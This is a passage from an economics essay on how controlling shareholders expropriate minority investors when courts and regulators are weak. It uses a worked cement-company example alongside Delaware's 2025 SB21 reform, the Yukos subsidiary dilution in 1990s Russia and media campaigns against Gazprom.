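For the cement company, the counterpart of safety equipment might be a rule requiring the founder to publish the trucking contract and obtain an outside valuation before signing it. A regulator can easily see whether she has filed the documents, so a modest fine is enough. But the rule also burdens controllers whose contracts are fair. Glaeser and Shleifer accept this drawback, but prefer courts in countries where nobody can easily dominate a judge.

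Regulators lose their advantage if the firm becomes large enough. A factory ten times the size needs $10 million of equipment, and the inspector's fine has to rise to $20 million to make the owner buy it. In the model, dominating the inspector still costs her $5 million, which is less than the equipment costs.

Glaeser and Shleifer conclude that when every enforcer gives in this easily, "the optimal government policy is to do nothing." The accidents happen with or without the rule, and abolishing it at least saves the money that firms spend on evading it. Their example is an anti-monopoly commission that Russia set up in 1992 under pressure from Western donors. It could not stand up to the large enterprises, so it drew up lists of small firms, such as bakeries, that might abuse their local market power. The bakers often had to pay bribes to get off the list. Bhattacharya and Daouk similarly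 find that an unenforced insider trading law can be worse than none. Doing nothing reduces waste, but it does not protect minority shareholders.

Many economists doubt that regulators resist business better than judges do, because industries often capture the agencies that supervise them. Glaeser and Shleifer reply that Americans around 1900 worried much more about corrupt judges, and that capture became a leading concern only later. Their reply does not settle the matter, because a large firm may deal with one regulator for decades and could spread the cost of dominating it over hundreds of decisions.

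### The right to stop a deal

The form of a shareholder's rights also affects how easily a controller can defeat them. *Securing Property Rights* compares two ways of protecting a farmer from a mine that pollutes his land. One is a right to damages, under which the mine can pollute but must pay for the harm. The other is a right to an injunction, a court order that stops the pollution.

If courts are honest, damages work better because the mine pollutes only when its profit exceeds the harm, and the farmer loses nothing. But a judge who awards damages has to estimate the harm, and a powerful mine can persuade or bribe him to put it near zero. It is harder to deny that there is sludge on the field. Glaeser and colleagues therefore assume that powerful polluters can manipulate the amount of damages but not the finding that they have polluted.

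Suppose the pollution worth allowing would add 2 points of net benefit on average, the rest would subtract 4, and the farmer and the mine can reach a deal half the time. Injunctions stop all pollution unless the mine buys the farmer's permission, so they yield half of the 2 points, or 1. Damages yield the full 2 points, minus 4 times the share of mines powerful enough to pollute without paying. Injunctions are better if that share is above 25%.

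Bargaining works well with injunctions because the mine has to pay before it pollutes. With damages, a farmer would have to pay a powerful mine to stop, and the mine could take his money and keep polluting, since the court would award him nothing for the broken promise either.

For the cement company, an injunction is like a rule that the founder cannot sign the trucking contract unless most of the outsiders vote for it. In a claim for damages, the judge must decide what the haulage should have cost, and the founder's experts will testify that her price was fair. It is much simpler to decide whether the outsiders approved the contract. If the founder needs their votes, she also has to offer terms they like.

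When many people each hold a right to stop something, any one of them can hold out for more money. Behrer, Glaeser and colleagues (2016), in a later version of *Securing Property Rights*, find that injunctions then block too much worthwhile activity and that regulation may be better. Company law can reduce this problem by letting a majority of the outside shareholders decide for all of them. But no form of right helps if the judge ignores even the plainest facts or takes away the shareholders' votes, as a Russian court did to minority shareholders in subsidiaries of the oil company Yukos.

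### Changing the law instead of the judge

A controller who cannot influence a judge may still change the law the judge applies. A high *V* is no protection against this, because a judge who cares about ruling correctly will apply the new law as faithfully as the old one. In Delaware, the legal home of many of the largest American companies, powerful shareholders recently pressed for such a change.

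In January 2024 Kathaleen McCormick, who heads Delaware's specialist business court, the Court of Chancery, cancelled a $56 billion pay award from Tesla to its chief executive, Elon Musk. As Bell, Kristy and colleagues recount in *Open for Business*, she found that Musk controlled Tesla with 21.9% of its shares and that most directors were not independent of him. Tesla's other shareholders approved the award a second time, but in December she again refused to allow it. Delaware's Supreme Court later overturned her first decision because of the remedy she chose, without ruling on whether Musk was a controller.

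An American company can choose which state's company law applies to it by choosing where to incorporate. Several prominent companies left Delaware, mainly for Nevada and Texas. In late January 2025 the press reported that Meta, which Mark Zuckerberg controls, was considering reincorporating in Texas. The next day, according to Quartz, Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, met lawyers who had represented Musk, Meta and Tesla. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the resulting bill, Senate Bill 21, took shape in the offices of a law firm that had represented Musk. Legislators introduced it on 17 February, and Meyer signed it on 26 March.

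A controller who wanted to do business with her own company used to need approval from both a committee of independent directors and a majority of the minority shareholders to avoid a judge's full review of the deal's fairness. Khoo and Tallarita (2025), in *The Price of Delaware Corporate Law Reform*, explain that either approval is now enough, unless the controller is buying out the other shareholders. Delaware's reform also restricts shareholders' access to company records and excludes anyone with less than a third of the votes from the definition of a controller, which would have excluded Musk with his 21.9%.

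The cement founder could now have a committee of two or more directors approve the trucking contract, without asking the outsiders. She elects the board that picks the committee. As Debevoise & Plimpton's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor* (2026) explains, the law presumes that a director is disinterested if the board has found him independent under stock exchange rules, though shareholders can try to rebut the presumption. If the approval stands, the outsiders can get neither an injunction nor damages.

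A shareholder in Clearway Energy challenged the law in a case very like the trucking contract. He alleged that the company had overpaid its majority shareholder for an asset related to a wind project in Idaho (Bookout, Micheletti and Larkin, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions Providing Safe Harbors*). The deal came before the new law, but he sued after it. He argued that the legislature had unconstitutionally taken away both a claim he already had and the court's power to give him a remedy.

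On 27 February 2026, in *Rutledge v. Clearway*, Delaware's Supreme Court rejected both arguments. It held that the Court of Chancery could still hear such claims and decide whether a deal met the law's conditions, and that the legislature could change the standard. It saw the shareholder's interest less as property than as "an anticipated continuance of the existing law". A legislature can therefore weaken the rules that make his shares valuable, even for deals that controllers have already made.

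### What investors thought of the change

If the law made expropriation easier, share prices in Delaware companies should have fallen when investors heard about it. Khoo and Tallarita compared the 1,000 largest Delaware companies with the 1,000 largest American companies incorporated elsewhere, around the first trading day after the announcement. The Delaware companies did 1.4% worse, a loss of roughly $700 billion. Among Delaware companies, those with a shareholder who held more than 15% of the votes did 1.5% worse than the others. Companies with two classes of shares, which often give founders extra votes, did 2.3% worse than companies with one.

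*Did SB21's Changes to Delaware Corporate Law Harm Shareholders?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), by two economists at the consultancy Charles River Associates, compares Delaware companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, with the index's other members from the bill's introduction to its signing. The difference was indistinguishable from zero, and companies with two classes of shares did no worse than the rest.

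The Charles River economists describe their analysis as simple and did not adjust for differences in size or industry. Ordinary price movements over more than five weeks could easily hide an effect of 1.4%. Khoo and Tallarita's study is more careful, and the larger losses at companies with powerful shareholders fit the critics' theory. But all their Delaware companies share one event date, so other news that day could have affected the same kinds of company. A loss of $700 billion also seems very large for a law that mostly concerns deals between companies and their insiders. The evidence suggests that the law did some harm to minority shareholders in controlled companies, but it does not establish how much.

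### Predictability or self-service

Supporters of the bill said the courts had become unpredictable. Meyer told reporters that companies complained of a loss of "clarity, predictability and fairness", according to WHYY's *‘Shakedown’*. The argument has some force. *What Europe Can Learn from the Law Economics of Delaware SB 21* (2026) distinguishes controllers who use their power to pursue a valuable long-term plan from those who use it to extract money. A court that treats both with suspicion will discourage some deals that benefit everyone. Lawsuits are also expensive. The lawyers who challenged Musk's pay won $345 million in fees, as Spotlight Delaware reported in February 2025.

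Critics of Delaware's corporate law overhaul called it the "billionaire's bill" and thought that controllers were choosing their own rules. Their best evidence is that the law also covers past deals, unless someone had already sued over them by 17 February 2025. Making the law more predictable in future did not require that. WHYY's *Delaware Gov. Meyer signs corporate law overhaul legislation* reports that one legislator, Frank Burns, said shareholders were examining Meta's records for two possible claims that they could now never bring. The legislature rejected his amendment.

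Texas has gone further in limiting who can sue. Its Senate Bill 29 lets companies require a shareholder to own up to 3% of the stock before suing directors on the company's behalf. Gibson Dunn's *Federal Court Enforces Texas SB 29 To Bar Derivative Suits* (2026) describes the case of Vladimir Gusinsky, who owned 100 of Southwest Airlines' roughly 491 million shares. A 3% threshold would have required almost 15 million. A federal judge dismissed his lawsuit in March 2026, even though he had complained to the board before Southwest adopted its threshold. Such a threshold stops people from buying a few shares in order to sue, but it would also stop every outsider in the cement company from suing alone, however much the founder had taken.

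Delaware's legislators responded to a threat, much as a judge does in the court model, but no single company could have carried it out, because the danger was that many would leave together. Incorporation brings the state more than $2.2 billion a year, about a third of its budget, while any one company pays at most $250,000 in franchise tax, according to Spotlight Delaware (2025). In Semafor's *MAGA offers corporations cover to flee Delaware*, the bill's sponsor, Bryan Townsend, compared the danger to a bank run. The mass departure never came, although some companies kept leaving after the law passed.

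This is very different from bribery. Companies may lawfully threaten to move, opponents campaigned against the bill in public, and elected legislators voted on it and can repeal it. Judges can still refuse to protect a deal if the directors who approved it had a stake in it or the shareholders who voted for it were misinformed. No controller could dictate the outcome of a case, as the founder can when the gap in power reaches 10. But when a company overpays its controller with the approval of a properly constituted committee, a minority shareholder is no more likely to recover the money than if the controller had bribed the judge.

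## Russia in the 1990s: a strong company law without independent enforcers

Russian company law in the 1990s gave minority shareholders more protection on paper than most rich countries do. Unlike Delaware's controllers, some Russian controllers defeated the law without getting it changed. The Russian law's drafters had expected weak courts and tried to design around them, so Russia is a good test of whether well-drafted rules can work without independent enforcers.

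After the Soviet Union collapsed, the Russian government turned thousands of state enterprises into companies and quickly gave away or sold their shares. Millions of Russians became small shareholders in companies that someone else controlled, and the country's judges had almost no experience of company law.

### A law for shareholders to enforce themselves

Black, the law professor who later listed the 25 institutions, helped to draft a model statute for Russia, which became the basis for the company law it adopted at the end of 1995. *A Self-Enforcing Model of Corporate Law* (Kraakman and Black, 1996) explains the thinking behind it. A Delaware judge can decide after the event whether a deal between a company and its controller was fair, drawing on expert witnesses and a century of earlier cases. Russia had none of this. Kraakman and Black therefore wanted a law under which large outside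 shareholders could protect themselves with as little help from the courts as possible. The law would specify who had to approve a decision and leave those people to judge its merits.

One of its tools is cumulative voting for directors. Suppose a company has nine directors and 100 shares, of which the controller holds 51 and outsiders hold 49. In an ordinary election, shareholders vote on each seat separately, so the controller wins all nine. Under cumulative voting, each share carries nine votes, and its owner can give all nine to the same candidate, so an outsider with 11 shares can give one candidate 99 votes. To keep that candidate off the board, the other shareholders would have to give nine rivals at least 100 votes each, or 900 in total, but their 89 shares carry only 801. If all the outsiders work together, they can elect four of the nine directors.

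The controller still wins any vote that needs only a bare majority. But the outsiders' directors can see the company's papers and hear about its plans in advance. Under the Russian law, a deal involving between a quarter and half of the company's assets needed every director's agreement, so one minority director could force a shareholder vote on it.

Another tool was approval by people with no stake in the other side of a deal. If the controller had a personal interest in a contract, the disinterested directors had to approve it, and if the contract was large, so did a majority of the disinterested shareholders. The cement founder would have needed 36 of the 70 outsiders to approve her trucking contract.

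Kraakman and Black also preferred clear rules to general standards such as fairness. A clear rule, like an injunction against a polluter, spares the judge from estimating a price, and a corrupt judge who miscounts votes is easier to catch than one who misjudges fairness. Judges still have to interpret clear rules, and the *Guide to the Russian Law on Joint Stock Companies*, which explains the law section by section, reprints an important judicial interpretation of it.

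### The Yukos subsidiaries

Yukos was a holding company whose subsidiaries pumped much of Russia's oil. Mikhail Khodorkovsky's banking group, Menatep, acquired a large stake in it through "loans for shares", a scheme in which selected businessmen lent the government money against shares in 12 companies. The government did not repay the loans, and the lenders sold the shares, usually to themselves. Treisman (2010) calculates in *"Loans for Shares" Revisited* that 45% of Yukos sold for about $160 million when its stock market value was about $290 million.

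Yukos in turn owned about 51% of each of its main oil-producing subsidiaries, so it gained about 49 cents from every dollar of profit it shifted from them to itself. It could do this by buying their oil too cheaply, the reverse of the trucking contract.

Shareholders in the parent company, Yukos, faced a similar problem. Kraakman, Black and Tarassova (2000), in *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance*, point out that Yukos reported revenue of $8.60 a barrel in 1996, about $4 less than they think it should have received. On that estimate, more than 30% of the revenue it was due never reached its accounts.

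In 1999 Yukos asked its subsidiaries' shareholders to approve contracts to sell oil to Yukos far below the market price. It also asked them to approve issuing new shares to little-known offshore companies, equal to between 194% and 243% of the existing shares. If outside shareholders held 49% of a subsidiary, the smallest of these issues would cut their stake to 17% and the largest to 14%.

Issuing the new shares required 75% of the votes cast. Yukos held only 51% of all votes, so outsiders could block the plan if holders of a little over 17% voted against it. The investor Kenneth Dart owned about 12% of three subsidiaries, so he needed allies with little more than 5%.

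The day before the meetings, a judge ruled that the minority shareholders had been acting together in breach of competition law and disqualified them from voting. When they arrived anyway, guards kept them out. Yukos's 51% was enough for a valid meeting, and since nobody else voted, Yukos cast all the votes. The subsidiaries counted its shares as disinterested even on deals in which Yukos had an interest, and every proposal passed.

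Russia's securities commission looked into the affair, but its chairman, Dmitri Vasiliev, resigned that October, complaining that he lacked the power to protect investors.

Khodorkovsky accused Dart of greenmail, obstructing a company to be bought out at an inflated price. The accusation could have been true, because any rule that lets a minority block a decision also lets it charge for its consent. Treisman lists greenmail among the real risks that buyers of Russian companies faced. But a controller who thinks a minority shareholder is asking too much can refuse to pay and leave things as they are, without tripling the number of shares. Yukos eventually settled with Dart, who, unlike a retired oil worker with a few shares, could afford a long and public fight.

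### What the shares were worth

The law also let shareholders who opposed certain major decisions require the company to buy their shares at market value. But in the Yukos subsidiaries, the buy-back price was very low for companies that owned so much oil.

It is hard to say exactly how low the sale prices were. Treisman argues that valuing Russian oil companies at Western prices per barrel of reserves is extremely misleading, because it ignores their debts and risks. Khodorkovsky put Yukos's debts at $3 billion when he bought into it. In 1995 investors also expected a Communist to win the next presidential election and cancel the sales. New owners had to fight the old managers for control, and some of those managers had friends in the local police or organised crime.

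Stock market prices have the opposite fault, because they already reflect the theft investors expect. Yukos's market value fell from $646 million in October 1995 to $235 million at the end of 1999. Cheaper oil and the Russian financial crisis of 1998 explain some of the fall, but investors had also seen how Yukos treated minority shareholders. If the law requires a controller to pay market value, and investors expect him to steal, his bad reputation lowers the price he must pay.

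Black tried to measure this discount in *The Corporate Governance Behavior and Market Value of Russian Firms* (2001). For 21 companies, he calculated the ratio of their 1999 market value to one investment bank's rough estimate of what they would be worth in the West, then compared that ratio with another bank's ranking of how they treated shareholders. A one-standard-deviation improvement in the ranking, roughly the step from an average company to one that behaves better than five out of six, was associated with an eightfold increase in value. He called the test crude, and companies that cheated their shareholders may well have been worse in other ways too. Even so, the gap is much larger than the one La Porta and colleagues found between common-law and civil-law countries in their sample of wealthy countries.

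### Where each rule needed an enforcer

Every rule in the Russian law assigned a decision to a particular group of people, but the rules could not force the controller to accept who belonged to that group or what it had decided.

| Rule | How a controller can defeat it | Who would have to stop him |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative voting | Refuse to count the outsiders' votes, or hide the company's papers from their director | A court that seats the director and orders the company to open its files |
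| 75% approval for new shares | Get the outsiders disqualified, as Yukos did | A judge who refuses, or a higher court that quickly reverses him |
| Approval by disinterested shareholders | Count his own shares as disinterested, as Yukos did | A court or regulator that decides who has an interest |
| Buy-back at market value | Choose a low valuation | An independent valuer, or a court that can correct him |
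| The right to attend and vote | Put guards on the door | The police |

Cumulative voting is the closest to self-enforcing, because it needs only an honest vote count. It was also the least useful to the outsiders in 1999, since a minority director could warn them about a plan but could not stop the judge from disqualifying them.

The judge used a different statute, so the company law's clear wording did not stop him. The drafters could make the rules on share issues precise, but they had no control over competition law, tax law or the criminal code, any of which might give a judge grounds for excluding a shareholder. Timing also mattered, because even if an appeal court had restored the outsiders' votes in six months, the offshore companies would already have owned the new shares.

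The rules still forced Yukos to call meetings, obtain a court order and take the outsiders' votes away in public, when a weaker law would have let it simply outvote them. In the earlier model, this raised *k*. But most of these steps cost about the same at an oil producer as at a bakery, and an oil producer is worth far more to steal. The law may have protected shareholders in ordinary Russian companies, where a court order cost more than the controller could gain, while failing in the largest ones.

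We cannot credit Polish regulators with all of the difference between how controllers behaved in Poland and in Russia. Poland enforced its rules better, but it also had no oil industry like Russia's to fight over, so a controller who obeyed the law in Warsaw often gave up much less than one in Siberia.

### The drafters' verdict

Kraakman and colleagues had supported rapid privatisation, hoping that the profit motive would soon revive state enterprises, and were disappointed by the results. They conclude that selling large firms quickly leads to massive self-dealing unless the country already has good institutions to control it. They think a country just emerging from central planning is unlikely to have such institutions, and they consider building them central to privatising large firms successfully.

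Kraakman and colleagues' self-enforcing law was supposed to make up for weak institutions while better ones developed. Instead, by their own account, Russia sold control of its largest enterprises cheaply to people already skilled at skimming, who used their new wealth to corrupt the government further and block reforms that might have restrained them. The court model predicts this spiral where courts are weak, and Russia planned to strengthen its courts only after it had given controllers the money.

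Better enforcement would have limited the stripping, but Kraakman and colleagues do not think it would have revived the economy by itself. They also blame punitive taxes, corrupt officials, organised crime and a hostile bureaucracy, which could outweigh any incentive to run a company well. Some of these problems make the stripping worse. A manager whose company could not survive paying its taxes will hide its profits from the tax inspector, and then he cannot easily show them to the shareholders. Kraakman and colleagues do not claim that leaving the companies with the state would have prevented theft, though there might have been somewhat less of it.

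Fox and Heller (2000), in *Corporate Governance Lessons*, put more weight on how the government structured the companies when it privatised them, and trace Russia's poor corporate governance to that. The Yukos case partly supports this. A holding company with 51% of a subsidiary has a permanent reason to move profits out of it. If Yukos had owned the subsidiaries outright, and the outsiders had held shares in Yukos instead, it would have gained nothing by underpaying for its own oil. This would have removed one opportunity for theft without the need for a judge. But the missing $4 a barrel in Yukos's 1996 accounts suggests that the controllers would have found another, and the outsiders would then have needed a judge.

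### Did better-run companies make up for it?

Several economists have defended the concentration of ownership that followed, arguing that once a few owners held most of the shares, they stopped stripping their companies of assets and started to run them properly.

The best evidence comes from *The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism* (Guriev and Rachinsky, 2005), which uses a World Bank survey that traced the ultimate owners of about 1,700 large firms in 2003. Twenty-two groups of private Russian owners, whom the paper calls oligarchs, controlled about 40% of the sample by sales or employment. The ten largest family or ownership groups held 60% of the country's stock market, a higher share than in any other country with data. Where an oligarch was a firm's largest owner, he controlled 79% of it on average.

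They then compared output growth between 2001 and 2002 at about 1,000 industrial firms, after allowing for changes in capital and workforce and for industry and region. Firms under oligarchs did about 8% better than firms under other private Russian owners, and foreign-owned firms did about 11% better. The oligarchs achieved this mainly by producing more, since they did not cut jobs significantly faster than anyone else.

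Treisman, building on earlier work with Andrei Shleifer, reaches a similar conclusion about the loans-for-shares companies. He agrees that the auctions looked corrupt and that for three years the winners did all they could to squeeze out minority shareholders. But he finds that the companies later performed far better than comparable state-owned ones and helped drive Russia's growth after 1999.

The 8% figure is uncertain. Guriev and Rachinsky found no significant difference in growth in earlier years, and until 2002 oligarch firms were less productive than other private ones. They had ownership data for only one point in time, and they acknowledge that oligarchs may have picked firms that were about to grow anyway, or may have profited from political connections. I would add another doubt, because the study measures output by sales revenue. If an oil producer stops selling its oil to its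 parent at a fraction of the market price, its revenue rises sharply even if it produces no more oil. Some of the gain in productivity could therefore reflect the end of this theft rather than higher production.

Suppose, though, that the whole gain is real. La Porta and colleagues' model of how much a controller takes shows why concentrated ownership might produce that gain and who would benefit. The table applies the model to a subsidiary like those of Yukos. It uses the earlier cost formula and assumes that the controller receives all the new shares, equal to 243% of the old ones, for free.

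| | Outsiders' stake | Profit diverted | Profit wasted | Outsiders receive | Controller receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong protection (k = 10) | 49% | 5% | 1% | 47% | 52% |
| Weak protection (k = 0.7), before the new shares | 49% | 70% | 17% | 15% | 68% |
| Weak protection (k = 0.7), after the new shares | 14% | 20% | 1% | 11% | 87% |

When shareholder protection is weak, the new shares make the company much more efficient. The controller now openly owns most of the profit, so he has less reason to waste money moving it in secret, and this waste falls from 17% of profits to 1%. The outsiders lose less than we might expect, because he was already taking most of what their 49% entitled them to.

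This is about the best case for the dilution, and it depends entirely on comparing the last row with the middle one. Strong protection would have cut the waste just as far and left the outsiders with about four times as much. Anyone making the efficiency argument assumes that nobody would enforce the law, then credits the controller with needing to break it less often. The argument is reasonable as a claim about Russia's national income, but no one used the extra output to compensate the people who lost their shares.

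Another defence is that minority shareholders in Russia could do extremely well despite its badly compromised courts. Treisman calculates that $150 million spread across the Russian stock market at its low point in September 1998 would have grown to $8.4 billion by May 2008. The same sum invested in November 1995 would have grown to $5.2 billion, and Treisman thinks that investor would probably still have been a billionaire after losing some of it to dilution and other sharp dealing.

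They could do so partly because fear of theft had made the shares cheap, and the theft was milder than investors had expected. That reward went to people who bought after the price had fallen, not to earlier owners such as an oil worker who received shares in the privatisation and sold them in despair in 1998. The calculation also covers a basket of companies, and an investor who held only shares in a Yukos subsidiary would have done much worse. It spans a great rise in oil prices and ends near the market's peak.

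Still, the Russian market could not have risen so far if every controller had kept taking everything. Guriev and Rachinsky note that Khodorkovsky and another oligarch, Vladimir Potanin, expropriated outside investors as late as 1999 but championed corporate transparency a few years later, before the state seized Yukos. Russian judges had not become independent in the meantime, so the two men must have had other reasons to stop.

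## What restrains a controller when the enforcers are dominated

Khodorkovsky gave his own reasons to the Financial Times in 2001, in remarks that Dyck, Volchkova and Zingales (2006) quote in *The Corporate Governance Role of the Media*. He wanted Yukos to become very big, and few very big companies stay off the stock market. It needed cheap capital, which meant being open with investors. It also had many workers and ecological responsibilities, so secrecy would make it unpopular. He also thought the state could nationalise a privately held company much more easily than a listed one.

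He was thinking about people who could refuse him something he wanted or take away something he had, and he didn't mention judges. Most restraints that survive when a controller dominates the enforcers depend on such people, so they last only as long as the controller still needs or fears somebody.

### The controller's dilemma

Kraakman and colleagues describe the choice facing a Russian controller whom no court would stop. He could run his company honestly, in which case it might grow but he would have to share the profits, or he could strip it and share nothing but give up the chance of growth. His decision depended on how much growth he stood to lose, his share of the profits, how long he expected to keep control, his access to capital, the business climate, his skill and his morals.

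Suppose the cement company will pay $10 million in dividends next year, growing by 5% a year after that if the founder runs it honestly. She owns 30% and discounts future money by 10% a year, so $110 next year is worth the same to her as $100 today. Her dividends are worth $3 million ÷ (0.10 − 0.05), or $60 million. Or she could sell the kilns, move the cash abroad and end up with $40 million.

| What changes | Value of her honest dividends | What she does |
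|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $60 million | Runs the company |
| Growth falls to 2% | $37.5 million | Strips it |
| She owns only 15% | $30 million | Strips it |
| Officials take half of all declared profit | $30 million | Strips it |
| She may soon lose the company, so she discounts by 25% | $15 million | Strips it |
| She discounts by 25% but owns 90% | $45 million | Runs the company |

The controller's time horizon has the largest effect, because someone who expects to lose a company soon gives up little by ruining it. Andrei Yakovlev (in Ikemoto and Iwasaki, eds., *Corporate Governance in Transition Economies*, 2004) argues that Russia's dominant owners began to look further ahead once they had concentrated ownership in their own hands in the late 1990s, and that this helped major companies treat their shareholders better. But those owners also held larger stakes than before, which alone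 could have stopped them from stripping their companies, as the last row of the table shows.

Skill can make a founder more or less likely to strip the company. A founder who cannot make it grow would value her honest dividends at $30 million, less than the $40 million she could get by stripping it, while one who is good at hiding money might get more than $40 million. Morals may restrain a founder even when stripping is more profitable, but somebody less scrupulous can buy her out. If she discounts by 25%, her honest dividends are worth $15 million to her. A crook could pay her $30 million for her position and still make $10 million by selling the kilns.

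The second row shows how a modest fall in the company's growth can ruin its outside shareholders. Under an honest founder, their 70% would be worth $140 million at 5% growth and $87.5 million at 2%. But at 2% growth the founder strips the company, and they get nothing.

Something like this may have happened in the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98. Johnson, Boone and colleagues (1999) found in *Corporate Governance in the Asian Financial Crisis* that measures of corporate governance, especially how well minority shareholders were protected, explained the falls in emerging countries' currencies and stock markets better than standard macroeconomic measures. They suggest that where governance is weak, managers steal more when prospects worsen, so share prices fall further. *Ownership Structure, Corporate Governance, And Firm Value*, which covers over 800 firms in eight East Asian countries,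 reports evidence consistent with this view. Neither study observed the theft itself, and countries that protect shareholders badly may also have had weaker banks or worse governments. Russia also fits the pattern, as a wave of abuses followed its financial crisis in 1998.

Controllers sometimes do the opposite and put their own money into a struggling company. Friedman, Johnson and Mitton found examples of this after the Asian crisis, and argue that debt can commit a controller to doing it. If the cement company will collapse unless somebody pays its creditors $5 million, a founder who expects to get $60 million from it if it survives will pay them herself. This helps the outsiders, but it doesn't show that she is honest, because she would also pay to save a company she intended to keep robbing.

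### Stealing from a healthy company

The founder's third choice is to keep the company running and divert its profits every year. Suppose protection is weak enough (*k* = 0.7) for her to take the whole $10 million, wasting $3.5 million of it. Suppose also that the company never grows, because nobody will invest in a firm that shows no profit. She then receives $6.5 million a year indefinitely, which is worth $65 million to her today, more than the $60 million from honest dividends.

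If honest management could deliver growth of 6% rather than 5%, her dividends would be worth $75 million and she would leave the outsiders alone. The loss of growth therefore protects them only if stealing slows the company enough, and it may not slow it at all. When a controller issues himself new shares, as Yukos planned to do in its subsidiaries, the oil wells produce as much as before and only the division of the profits changes.

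Stealing slows a company down mainly when the company needs outsiders' money to grow. A founder who can pay for new kilns out of existing profits loses little by scaring investors away.

### Selling shares again

Armando Gomes (2000), in *Going Public without Governance*, modelled controllers who sell shares over time in countries where the law does not protect minority shareholders. He showed that these controllers can still build a reputation for treating shareholders well, because investors who see a controller take too much will pay less for the shares she sells next.

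Suppose the founder still owned 80 of the cement company's 100 shares and planned to sell 50 of them over several years. Investors pay $2 million a share if they trust her and $500,000 if they don't. If she is caught stealing $10 million before she sells any of the 50 shares, she loses $75 million on them, so she doesn't steal. Once she has only five left to sell, getting caught costs her $7.5 million, so stealing the $10 million is profitable.

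If everyone knew which sale would be her last, investors would expect her to steal after it and would pay only $500,000 a share. She would then gain nothing by protecting her reputation in the sale before that, so investors would expect her to steal after that one too, and so on back to the first. Reputation restrains her only if investors are unsure when she will stop selling, or think she may be the kind of person who would not steal anyway. Dividends are lower in countries with weak shareholder rights, which also suggests that reputation is a limited substitute for law.

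Gilson and Schwartz (2014), in *Contracting About Private Benefits of Control*, ask why anybody buys a minority stake where courts are ineffective and most companies rarely sell shares. Controlled companies with minority shareholders are common in these countries, even though investors should expect the controller to take everything and should therefore refuse to buy. The shares sell at much larger discounts than those of controlled companies in countries with better courts.

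One of Gilson and Schwartz's explanations is the business group. A cement company might sell new shares once in ten years, which gives investors few chances to punish its founder. If she controls ten companies that each sell shares once a decade, she needs new investment about once a year, and investors she cheated in cement can refuse to finance her shipping line. Gilson and Schwartz therefore expect groups to be more common in poorer countries, and their controllers to steal less there than many economists assume. They cite research that supports both predictions. But a group also gives its controller more ways to steal, because she could use any contract between two of its companies the way the trucking contract was used.

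The same reasoning applies to governments, the extreme case of a controller who dominates the enforcers. A state that owns most of an oil company also writes its tax law and runs the courts that would hear a shareholder's complaint. Gilson and Schwartz think China's government has reason to treat minority shareholders tolerably, because it controls so many companies that investors can expect some of them to need money every year. A state that owns a single oil company has much less reason to. Gilson and Schwartz report that Brazil's Petrobras had the lowest price relative to its accounting value of any of the world's 100 largest companies. This fits their theory, but one company is weak evidence, and investors may have had other worries about Brazil.

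### Customers, suppliers and the shape of the company

People who trade with a company also take risks. A builder who designs a bridge around the founder's cement has to trust her not to raise the price halfway through. Gilson and Schwartz suggest that he might look at how she treats her minority shareholders, who act as "reputational canaries". If she robs people who can't fight back, she may rob him too. But the builder needs somewhere else to buy cement, and he has to know how much taking is normal. Gilson and Schwartz concede that their account doesn't explain how he would know.

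Competition restrains her more directly. If she drains money the company needs for new equipment, rivals will take its customers. She could drain a monopoly for much longer. Gilson and Schwartz cite a study by Guadalupe and Pérez-González that found controllers extracted less where competition was more intense.

A controller can also arrange a company so that theft would be conspicuous. The trucking contract disguises theft because cement companies need trucks. If the founder owned no firm that could plausibly trade with the cement company, any large payment to her would stand out. Gilson and Schwartz note that the founders of Google and Facebook, who kept control through special voting shares, owned no supply businesses through which they could drain their companies. But exposure deters a founder only if somebody will react to it, and she could still buy a trucking firm later.

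Who the other shareholders are can also matter. If the cement company's main customers own shares in it, they will probably notice when money disappears and can take their business elsewhere. In Chile, five private pension funds together hold enough shares in many companies to elect a director. But they rely on a law that requires cumulative voting, and Russia's version of that law helped little after a judge disqualified the voters.

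### A press campaign in Russia

Dyck and colleagues tested whether publicity could protect shareholders when courts could not. In their framework, a controller will refrain from an abuse only if

expected benefit < (p₁ × R₁) + (p₂ × R₂) + … + (π × P)

Here *p₁* is the chance that one audience hears of the abuse and believes it, and *R₁* is what the controller loses if that audience thinks badly of him. Every other audience has a similar term. The last term is the chance of legal enforcement, *π*, multiplied by the punishment, *P*. If the controller dominates the enforcers, *π* is close to zero and only the audiences can restrain him.

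Russia suited the test because abuses were frequent and blatant, its courts were easy to corrupt, and managers who had grown up with the Soviet press did not expect newspapers to cause them trouble. It also had the Hermitage Fund, an investment fund run by Bill Browder, which tried to embarrass companies by giving stories about them to Western newspapers.

For example, in Hermitage's campaign against the gas company Gazprom, Browder's head of research bought Moscow's company registration database from a street hawker. The fund combined it with data from the securities commission to work out who owned the firms that were receiving Gazprom's assets. On 25 October 2000 the Financial Times reported that people close to Gazprom's senior managers, including some of the managers' children, owned more than half of a pipeline builder that Gazprom had awarded large contracts. Two days later the market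 regulator confirmed that it had asked Gazprom for an explanation. Investors won an independent audit, the board took the power to approve any further dilution, and in May 2001 the government replaced the chief executive.

Browder found lawsuits useful for publicity even when Hermitage lost. He said that Hermitage had lost 31 of its 32 lawsuits, but that newspapers printed about 50 times as many words when a case began as when a judge dismissed it. A lawsuit also let journalists repeat an accusation without fear of a libel claim.

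Successful campaigns are more likely to be remembered, so Dyck and colleagues looked for a full list of abuses, including the forgotten ones. They used a weekly bulletin of corporate actions that might hurt outside investors, which the investment bank Troika Dialog published from December 1998 to July 2002. The bulletin listed 480 events, and 98 remained after they removed updates, minor matters and unclear cases. Not all of the 98 were illegal. In one, the oil company Tomskneft held a shareholders' vote on a dilutive share issue but announced on the day that it had moved the meeting to a distant town.

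Companies fully or partly reversed 28 of the 98 abuses. They at least partly reversed 59% of the 17 abuses that the Financial Times or the Wall Street Journal had covered, compared with 22% of the rest. After adjusting for the type and severity of the abuse, the size of the company and several other factors, Dyck and colleagues estimated that each additional article raised the chance of a full reversal by about five percentage points. Zingales gives the same figure, from the later published article, in a post also called *The Corporate Governance Role of the Media*.

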